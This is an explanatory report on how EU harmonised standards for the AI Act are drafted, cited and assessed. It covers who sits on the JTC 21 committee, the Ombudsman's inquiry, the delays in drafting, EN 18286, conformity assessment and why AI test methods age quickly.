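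In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, examined the committee's membership. It identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55% together (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). Nearly a quarter of that group came from American companies. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts academia's share at 16% and civil society's at 9%.

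The European Commission later cited a survey that seems to conflict with the Observatory's count. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the Commission, the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two counts may not be comparable. The Observatory identified 143 people, whereas Hennessy and Mügge cite a total of more than 1,000 experts. A self-employed consultant might also be counted as a consultancy by the Observatory and as an "independent" in the survey.

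Outsiders cannot resolve the difference, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of members and their employers. Even officials using the committee's internal platform can see only which national body appointed an expert. The code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. A consultant could therefore work for an AI company without the public knowing.

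A headcount can be a misleading measure of influence, because the leader of a working group probably has more say than a dozen members who rarely attend. For example, Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

### The cost of taking part

An expert who spends one day a week on a standard, for 45 weeks a year over three years, gives it 135 working days, not counting travel. A large AI company can make this part of someone's job, but a firm of ten people would notice the absence every week. National bodies may also charge for membership.

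European law recognises four organisations that represent groups with less money, and the EU helps to pay for their work on standards of all kinds. The European Commission gives these yearly averages:

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
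| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

A Commission evaluation from June 2025 found that EU money mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but that long procedures, the expense of participation and a lack of specialist skills still hold them back. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, but ECOS mostly follows the AI work from a distance.

The four organisations have a right to join European committees but cannot vote. ISO and IEC committees decide case by case whether to let them take part. Hennessy and Mügge report that some of those committees have refused requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS for liaison status, the usual way for an outside organisation to contribute. These refusals matter in Europe because about 20 of SC 42's 82 AI standards, published or in preparation, overlap with JTC 21's programme, and much of the debate over an international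 text may be over before it reaches Europe.

### Poorer countries

SC 42 had 51 participating and 26 observing national members in late 2025, so over half of ISO's member countries had no formal role in the committee, and many of those countries are poor.

A poor country that participates has the same vote as the United States, but the vote comes late, after working groups have settled most of the text. A national body with one AI specialist cannot follow dozens of projects. Distance is also an obstacle, even for Europeans. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter managed to attend SC 42's October 2025 meeting in Sydney in person. ISO's support for some delegates from developing countries helps with fares but does not give their governments or companies more experts.

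Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should generally base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a country may end up basing its law on an AI standard it had no part in drafting. Such countries have even less say in JTC 21, where only European members vote, but a Kenyan developer who wants to sell high-risk AI in the EU still has to meet the AI Act.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

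In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about the Commission's supervision of CEN and CENELEC. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions, and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC themselves because they are private organisations. The Observatory wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, have consultants declare their clients, and bring about a better balance of interests.

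The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 and put 13 questions to the European Commission, which replied in February 2026. The Commission accepted that it has to monitor the standards work in detail and check the results, but said that the standards bodies are responsible for drafting. It refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because the rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems and so remove much of the technical knowledge. It also said it would have to refuse access to preparatory documents, since releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

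The Commission's point about conflicts of interest is a reasonable objection to banning company experts, but a weak one to naming their employers, which would exclude nobody. Publishing minutes is harder to justify, because participants may bargain less openly if they expect their concessions to appear online. Publishing a summary of the main disagreements and how the group resolved them would partly avoid this problem.

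Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she praised the detailed reply but asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of obtaining more transparency.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the European Commission. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she credited the Commission with concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable, a meaningful review of the substance of standards, and work to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She announced the outcome two days later in *Commission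 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Her suggestions are not binding, but the Commission has some leverage. It helps fund the European standards bodies and has been reviewing the 2012 regulation that gives them their official role. It could use either the funding or the regulation to require a public list of participants and their employers.

### Access to the text of standards

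Standards bodies sell their documents and use the income to pay for their work. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs. That is a small expense for a bank, but a job applicant would also have to buy the relevant standard to find out what requirements a recruitment tool had to meet, and might need several that refer to one another.

The practice is harder to defend when a standard has legal effect. In 2016, the EU Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know then asked the Commission for four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

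On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people need to be able to read the rules that may affect them. The ruling gives people a right to obtain the text from the Commission, but it does not by itself allow them to republish it, since the Court did not abolish copyright in standards.

In late 2024, ISO and IEC responded with their own lawsuit, challenging the Commission's release of European standards that reproduce their texts. They have a financial interest, since many European standards are copies of international ones and free access in Europe could reduce sales elsewhere. Their defenders can point out that someone has to pay for editing, translation and meetings, and that higher fees for participants would keep out groups that already struggle to attend.

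The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It accepts that it has to disclose harmonised standards once the EU cites them in its Official Journal, which is when they create a presumption of conformity. It argues that before then a draft has no legal effect and the ruling does not apply. The EU had not cited any standard written for the AI Act when the Commission replied to Anjinho. The ruling also does not cover ISO/IEC 42001 unless the EU cites it, however many companies hold certificates for it.

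Anjinho noted that the Court took no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants. The Observatory could therefore still argue in court that the public interest covers them too.

### Should experts settle questions of rights?

Legislators rarely know how to test a neural network, and they cannot amend a law whenever the methods improve. Committees of experts know more about testing and can update standards more easily. Bisconti and Galisai add that without shared standards, every company would have to invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare the results. The Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role because companies have much of the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. The conference paper *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* acknowledges that handing technical decisions to specialists has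 respectable precedents, such as central banking.

But the paper objects that corporations are strongly represented in the standards bodies, that there is little public oversight, and that participation is expensive. Central bankers, by contrast, have public mandates and known employers. The European consumer organisation BEUC goes further in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024). It opposes letting standards define ethical values or fundamental rights, and wants new EU laws checked to make sure they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

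The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in January 2025 that it was involved "much more than usual" in the work on AI standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, the European committee drafting the standards, and five of them come from the unit that supervises the AI Act. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with the detail of the requirements, the structure of the standards and the way they fitted together. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the cybersecurity draft was sent back for a comprehensive rewrite after a later review.

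Officially, these observers do not vote or draft. People involved in the work told Hennessy and Mügge that officials do step in when a text departs from the AI Act, though the researchers treat this evidence cautiously because it comes from a few confidential interviews. They also see such control as risky, since standards bodies owe much of their authority to their independence. A Commission policymaker told them that officials win arguments in these groups through knowledge and substance, and that political pressure does not work.

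Close supervision makes a standard more likely to match the law, but it cannot settle questions the law leaves open. The AI Act requires effective human oversight but does not specify what share of wrong rejections a recruiter must catch. A Commission official could reasonably approve a clause that requires 90%, and perhaps one that requires 70%.

BEUC is right that a technical committee should not make the final decision on such a number. The committee is still best placed to work out how to run the test, how many recruiters it needs and how to report the uncertainty. The Commission could then set the minimum in public, after hearing from employers and applicants. This would take longer, and officials would have to defend a figure that some people would find too low.

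## How does a voluntary standard gain legal force in the European Union?

A JTC 21 standard gains legal force when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. From then on, regulators must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, so a provider of high-risk AI can still sell in the EU without it if the provider meets the AI Act in some other way.

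### From a broad requirement to a citation

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products under a policy called the New Approach, in which legislators set "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards bodies. For example, a law can require that small children cannot choke on toys, and a standard can set a minimum size for the parts and a way to measure it. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the AI Act borrows this product safety model, unlike the EU's data protection law and its other recent digital laws.

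The European Commission starts the process with a standardisation request. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, the request sets out the scope, the timetable and the legal requirements that the standards should meet, and the Commission consults the standards bodies beforehand so that they will find it acceptable. The bodies can refuse a request, but the Commission records that CEN and CENELEC accepted the one on AI. They have to report on their progress every six months.

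Once a standard is finished, the European Commission checks whether it fulfils the request and gives the level of protection that the law demands. For AI, the Commission's own staff do this work. The Commission told the Ombudsman that when it relied on outside consultants, the drafts it received often had flaws that led to rejection or further revision.

A cited standard comes with an annex containing a table that matches its clauses to articles of the law. A row might link a clause on customer complaints to the article on monitoring products after sale. If no row mentions an article, following the standard creates no presumption of conformity with that article.

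A member state or the European Parliament can object that a cited standard does not fully satisfy the essential requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the presumption shifts

The European Commission explains in its guidance on AI standards that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Suppose an authority doubts that a seller of recruitment software has adequate testing procedures. A seller that designed its own procedures has to show that they meet the law, while one that followed a cited standard only has to show that it did so. The authority then has to explain why the procedures still fall short of the law.

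The Commission made a stronger claim to the Ombudsman, saying that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". The guidance is more accurate, because under the AI Act an authority can find that a system breaks the rules due to shortcomings in the standard behind it. The authority can also demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

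The presumption applies only if a company actually follows the standard, and claiming to do so on a website is not enough. It also applies only to the AI Act. If a rejected job applicant sues for discrimination under equality law, for example, the employer cannot use the software maker's compliance with a European standard as a defence.

### The standards that the AI Act needs

Articles 8 to 15 of the Act set the requirements for high-risk systems, and Article 17 requires their providers to run a quality management system. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, which the table combines into nine rows. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

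| Subject | Article | Main document | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
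| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A framework standard | In development |

The statuses come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The duties for most high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028.

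The Commission's list does not include technical documentation, which Article 11 covers. The Act itself lists what the documents must contain. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It will let small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form, which assessors must accept.

The Cyber Resilience Act provides a second way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. It sets security requirements for products with digital elements, and a high-risk AI system that meets them under the conditions in that law also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Companies that use this route may not need the delayed prEN 18282.

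The AI Act allows the same presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, but the Commission had not requested any standards for them by October 2026. The Commission refers their developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code can help a developer show that it complies with the Act, but only a harmonised standard creates the presumption.

### EN 18286, the first AI standard to be cited

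CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The standard carried no presumption of conformity until 14 October, when the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cited it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation five days later.

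The standard covers Article 17, which lists 13 things that a provider's quality management system must include. They fall into four broad groups:

- **Compliance:** a strategy for meeting the Act, including how the provider will assess its systems and manage changes to them.
- **Development:** procedures for design, quality control, testing, data and risk management, and a list of the technical standards the provider uses.
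- **After sale:** monitoring systems in use, reporting serious incidents, and communicating with authorities and customers.
- **Organisation:** records, resources, and a clear division of responsibility among managers and staff.

EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and updating such a system in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a way to turn legal requirements into verifiable processes.

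Incident reporting shows why providers need such processes. Under the AI Act, a provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, but the limit is ten days if someone may have died as a result and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that starts looking for the right person and authority only after the incident could easily miss the two-day limit. An auditor can check in advance whether the company has a way to receive reports at weekends, a rule for deciding which events are serious, and a named employee who contacts the authority.

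### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit the law. Apart from its different definition of risk, ISO/IEC 42001 omits or leaves optional much of what Article 17 requires. BSI (2026) compared parts of Article 17 with that standard and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management:

| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 offers | ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
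|---|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for processes, with optional controls |
| Procedures for managing data | Nothing | Optional controls |
| Monitoring of systems after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
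| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing | Nothing |

The optional controls are a serious problem for a law, because Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI to have procedures for managing data. The Digital Omnibus lets all providers adapt their quality management system to the size of their organisation, but they must still provide the level of protection the Act requires.

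BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI has a commercial interest in both standards, but the advice seems sound. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can build on its existing processes, but it cannot use that certificate to claim the presumption of conformity.

EN 18286, like ISO/IEC 42001, concerns how an organisation works. The accuracy of the organisation's products falls under Article 15, for which the standard is unfinished.

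The Act's wording also leaves doubt about whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. For high-risk systems, Article 40 ties the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which contains Articles 8 to 15, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Digital Omnibus did not change that sentence, but it added a passage about new standards that refers to a presumption for both sections. Legislators therefore seem to have intended the broader reading, and the Commission acted on it when it cited EN 18286. A provider that relies on the standard in court might still have to argue that the presumption extends to Article 17.

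### When a provider may assess itself

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Article 43 determines who carries it out, based mainly on what the system is for. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* reproduces the article with the 2026 changes.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
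| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The provider |
| AI covered by certain product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law requires |

Recruitment software belongs in the second row, so the company that makes it can do the assessment itself. Under this procedure, called *internal control*, the company checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against Articles 8 to 15. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

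The CE mark on such a tool rests on the maker's own declaration, though an employer might assume that an independent laboratory has tested it. The maker can pay a certification body for an audit against EN 18286, and some customers will probably ask for one, but the law does not require it. Following the standard gives the maker the presumption of conformity, with or without a certificate.

In the recitals, the explanatory part of the Act, legislators explained that they relied so heavily on self-assessment because professional certifiers have limited experience with these kinds of risk. They chose to restrict outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Their description of certifiers was fair in 2024, but errors in a widely used recruitment or credit-scoring tool can affect many thousands of people, who have no part in choosing the tool and little chance of spotting a fault. They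 depend on authorities examining such systems after they go on sale.

### Biometrics and regulated products

The rules for biometric systems are stricter and give companies an incentive to apply harmonised standards. A company that fully applies the standards can choose internal control. A company needs a notified body if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, if it applied only part of a standard, or if it chose not to use available common specifications. When the Commission has restricted the citation of a standard, the notified body examines only the restricted part.

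Following EN 18286 does not allow these companies to assess their own systems, because Article 43 refers to standards for the requirements in Section 2, and EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is outside that section. If the other standards are still uncited in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued common specifications, every provider of a new high-risk biometric system will need a notified body.

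The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of each system. It can ask for the data used in training and testing, and can run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. This goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Certificates for biometric systems last up to four years and can be renewed after a new assessment.

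Providers can choose any notified body, much as companies choose their own certification body. The exception is biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, for which a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment that the product already needs. A notified body that examines a medical device, for example, also examines its AI against Articles 8 to 15 and the quality management system against Article 17. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Manufacturers of products with high-risk AI keep that option only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Because the AI standards are delayed, some manufacturers could need a notified body for the first time.

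A provider has to repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and these do not count as substantial modifications. This rule partly solves the problem that arose in drafting ISO/IEC 42007, though a provider with broad enough plans could change a great deal without a new assessment.

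### How many notified bodies are there?

No official count of notified bodies designated under the AI Act is available, but the number in late 2026 was probably zero or close to it. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote in May 2026 that designation could begin only after the EU and member states had adopted the necessary implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. The legal steps it described are real, although its members have an interest in faster and simpler procedures.

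To become a notified body under the Act, a certification body applies to a notifying authority in its own country. The authority checks the applicant's independence, competence and resources, often using an accreditation, and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. BSI's accreditation for biometric systems is therefore a step towards designation, but does not by itself make BSI a notified body.

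Countries also need their own laws and authorities. Germany's implementing law cleared the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG* (2026), a press release from TÜV-Verband.

The shortage is most urgent for medical devices. Team-NB warned that there would be less than two years before August 2028 to designate notified bodies and then assess all the devices with AI. The Digital Omnibus partly eases the shortage by letting bodies already notified under certain product laws assess the AI in those products, if an authority has checked that they meet specified AI Act conditions, including relevant expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law allows it, they can submit a single application for designation under both laws.

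The Omnibus also gives the Commission a role as an assessor. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. The same institution would then have approved the standards, assessed the product and supervised it on the market. This avoids the conflict of interest that arises when a client pays its assessor and can go elsewhere, but the Commission may be reluctant to admit that its own assessment was wrong.

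### Common specifications as a fallback

If standards bodies do not deliver the standards, the Commission can write its own technical requirements, known as *common specifications*, under Article 41. Applying them creates the same presumption of conformity as applying a cited standard, and also lets providers of biometric systems use self-assessment.

The Commission cannot use this power whenever it likes. It must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

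- no standards body accepted the request;
- the standards bodies missed the deadline;
- the standards do not deal adequately with fundamental rights;
- the standards do not comply with the request.

The Official Journal must also contain no citation of a standard for the same requirements, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the dispute would be over what counts as a reasonable period. The EU has so far responded by giving the standards bodies more time and postponing companies' duties.

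Common specifications are less voluntary than standards. A provider that ignores a harmonised standard has to show that it meets the law, while one that ignores a common specification has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent to what the specification requires. For example, if the Commission required recruiters to catch at least 90% of wrong rejections, a company with a different method would have to show that it protects applicants equally well.

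Companies can reasonably worry that officials would write requirements that are hard to test or soon outdated. The Commission must consult an advisory forum of industry, small firms, civil society and academics, but it does not need a technical committee's consensus. In return, the public would know who chose the 90% figure and could read the text for free. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard for the same requirements, it must repeal the matching parts of its own specification.

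## Can AI standards be written faster without becoming weaker?

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write AI standards by April 2025, which would have given companies about 16 months to study them before the AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems took effect. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and the Commission revised its request in mid-2025. The European Parliament gives the new deadline as August 2025, while *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a JTC 21 secretariat presentation circulated to governments as a Council of the EU document, gives August 2026. Even by August 2026, only one of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, was ready.

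### Why the drafts were late

The secretariat told governments that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, and that agreement among so many interests took time. Many of the experts were also new to drafting standards. According to ETUC, the Commission mostly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. These explanations are compatible, because JTC 21 had plenty of members but probably few who could both test a neural network and write a clause that an assessor can check.

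Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, adds that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established good practice. A committee normally writes down what competent engineers already do, but JTC 21 had to work out some methods while writing them down.

European standards often take a long time to write. Adam Leon Smith points out that the main cement standard has been under revision for over a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body.

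Shortening only the voting would leave most of the delay in place, as the history of EN 18286 shows. The standard's public enquiry began in October 2025, about 29 months after the Commission's first request. Publication took another nine months and citation in the Official Journal nearly three more, for a total of 41 months. A formal vote lasts about eight weeks, less than a twentieth of that time.

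### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their standards work, first limited what else JTC 21 could take on. According to ETUC, on 30 September 2025 they postponed all new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the working groups had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards. The committee had many other projects. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website on standards and quality, counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development.

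Two weeks later the boards adopted a two-part package, which they called exceptional, meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

The first part lets CEN and CENELEC publish a draft without a formal vote if the national bodies approve it at the public enquiry. Normally the working group revises the draft in response to comments from the enquiry, and countries vote on the revised text. On the short route, the comments are left for the next edition, which JTC 21 would start preparing immediately after publication, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A company could spend a year building its procedures around a clause that the committee already planned to change.

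The second part gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in JTC 21. The group would finish each draft and send it to the responsible working group "for information and final comments". The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that these drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias.

Leaders of several AI standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC to ask them to restore the consensus process. They argued that handing drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the departure from consensus was "exceptional" and meant to deliver the standards on time, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU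 standard-setters say* (2025). They added that the working groups would still see every draft and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone.

The claim about internal rules is open to dispute, since CMS says the boards are relying on existing rules for shortening the procedure. The objection about consensus is harder to answer. The European Ombudsman has noted that CEN and CENELEC must make broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. For example, those drafting a standard on bias may decide which groups of job applicants a software maker has to test separately. A trade union that receives the finished text for "final comments" can still object, but by then the drafters have chosen an approach and have a deadline to meet.

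But a few people usually write a more coherent first draft of a standard than a hundred would, and a small drafting group does little harm if the full working group can reopen its choices. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair took the experts' concerns into account when preparing a plan for applying the measures.

### EN 18286 took the normal route

EN 18286 was the first candidate for the short route. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the draft failed the enquiry that closed in January 2026. ETUC reported that it fell short on both the number of countries in favour and the share of the population they represented. CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote only after a positive result, so the draft had to go through revision and a second vote.

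The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to each, and experts who disagreed could ask the group to reconsider. The group set aside five days in London in early March for those requests. At seven hours a day, that is less than two minutes for each of the 1,288 comments, so most must have depended on the editor's written response. CEN-CENELEC's record shows that the formal vote closed on 11 June, 20 weeks after the enquiry, and publication followed in July.

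National bodies had rejected a text that every expert in the working group was willing to accept. Unlike an individual expert, a national body has to consider companies, unions and authorities that had no expert in the group. If CEN and CENELEC had treated the experts' agreement as sufficient, they would have published a standard that too few countries supported.

The result also exposes a weakness in the short route. If a few more countries had voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could have published the draft and left all 1,288 comments for the next edition. ISO and IEC's rule is safer because they can skip the final vote only when the text needs no technical changes. CEN and CENELEC's exception depends on the number of votes in favour, even if the comments reveal serious faults.

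Other changes to the process probably do less harm. Before the public enquiry, the Commission now checks whether each requested draft fits the law. This adds work at the start, but it reduces the risk that countries approve a text the Commission then refuses to cite. JTC 21 also set strict time limits for resolving comments. These make the group focus on the important disagreements, although a small organisation with one expert may struggle to keep up.

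JTC 21 saved time on the risk management standard by leaving out a catalogue of risks. Experts had contributed material for it, but the working group set that material aside and planned to return to it in 2026, according to ETUC. A company could use the standard without the catalogue, but it would have to think of more of the risks itself, and two companies with similar products might come up with different lists.

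### Moving the law's deadline

The AI Act's duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying both dates to the availability of standards and other support. The final Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the first group, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for the second, a delay of 12 months.

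Those who wanted to wait had practical reasons. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to work out its own way to prove compliance, but a firm of ten people may have to guess how to comply. Providers of biometric systems would have been in the worst position, because they would have needed a notified body when probably none existed.

Delay harms the people these systems judge. If a recruitment tool assesses 10,000 suitable applicants a month and wrongly rejects 5% of them, it rejects 8,000 people over a 16-month delay. If proper human oversight would have caught 60% of those errors, the delay leaves 4,800 people without a correction. The AI Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, so a longer delay lets more systems avoid the rules.

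The Commission's original proposal to tie the duties to the standards would also have given companies a reason to delay the standards. Companies that must obey the AI Act employ many of the experts who write them, and slow drafting would have postponed the companies' own duties. Fixed dates largely remove this incentive, though companies can still hope that legislators will postpone the rules again.

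The Commission could have written common specifications instead, but it told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning any at that stage. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

### Ten doublings in a three-year cycle

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in November 2026 that the *time horizon* of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

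If the trend held, the time horizon would double ten times during a three-year drafting cycle, growing by a factor of 1,024. The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so that growth would take them to nearly 14 years of full-time work. A committee that began drafting tests today would be writing them for models very unlike those on sale when it finished.

That exact number is not a sound basis for planning, since the trend could slow down and METR's tasks mostly involve software. A program that ranks CVs doesn't become a thousand times better because coding agents do, although its maker may replace the model inside it several times. The mismatch is most serious for general-purpose models and agents built on them.

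By the same arithmetic, skipping an eight-week vote saves about half a doubling. Even if CEN and CENELEC cut a three-year process to 18 months, five doublings would still occur before publication. Faster procedures help, but committees also have to decide which requirements belong in a document that takes years to change.

### Which requirements age quickly

Test sets go out of date fastest. Once a set of questions or attacks is public, developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident, and a high score is then weak evidence of how a model handles new cases. Attackers also invent new methods. A test with 500 known tricks for extracting private data could be hard to pass in its first year and nearly useless in its third, because every serious product would block all 500.

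Thresholds have a similar problem. If recruiters using today's software can catch 90% of wrong rejections, 90% may be a reasonable minimum. If better explanations on the screen later let them catch 97%, products well below what is possible would still meet the old minimum. A committee can also set a threshold too high and exclude every available product, including some that are safer than current practice.

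Duties to keep records last much longer. In 2030, a company will still need to know where its training data came from, who approved a release and which version a customer was using when something went wrong. It will also need an employee who reports serious incidents on time. EN 18286 consists largely of such duties, which may partly explain why it was finished before the standards on accuracy and bias. In 2025, CMS advised companies to work first on data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing, so that later changes to the standards would need only small adjustments.

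Some lasting duties include details that go out of date. Bisconti and Galisai recommend that logs for AI systems that can act through other software record which tools the system used, with what settings and what result. A standard written for older systems might have required logging only the input and output. The duty to keep a log would still apply to the newer systems, but the list of things to log would need an update.

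Even definitions can become outdated. ISO and IEC published their main AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022. By late 2025, national bodies had approved an amendment on generative AI, and the committee was preparing another on AI agents, according to ETUC.

This difference between requirements suggests a better way to handle the delay in the AI Act. Legislators could have applied the duties on documentation, logging and incident reporting from August 2026 and postponed only those that depend on unfinished test methods. Companies would have objected to two sets of dates, and the duties overlap in places, but most providers could have begun keeping proper records before a committee agreed on how to measure bias.

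### What rigour means for a standard

A rigorous standard needs consensus, technical validation and legal fit, though critics of fast standards usually focus on consensus. Technical validation means that someone has tried the requirements and found that they work, and legal fit means that a company following the standard also complies with the law.

A standard can have agreement behind it and still lack national support or fail to fit a particular law. The first EN 18286 draft had the experts' consensus but not the countries' support. ISO/IEC 42001 had enough support to become an international standard, but the Commission found that it did not fit the AI Act.

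The normal procedure is weakest on technical validation, because national bodies can approve a test method that no laboratory has tried. By contrast, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the technical rules for the internet, makes a specification a full Internet Standard only after at least two independent implementations have worked together in practice.

AI tests need such trials because the same model can give different answers to the same question, so two laboratories can follow identical instructions and get different results. Bisconti and Galisai therefore argue that a test should count as reproducible if the measured property stays stable when conditions vary within set limits. They want laboratories to report confidence intervals and how much results differ between runs.

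In the earlier test, recruiters must catch at least 90% of 200 wrong rejections. If they would catch 87% in the long run with a certain product, they would still reach 180 by luck in about one test out of eight. A company that could repeat the test five times with new cases, and report only the best result, would have nearly an even chance of passing. The committee could prevent this by requiring more cases, a report of every attempt, or a confidence interval that lies entirely above the minimum. A trial with a few real products would probably reveal the problem before publication, while a vote might not.

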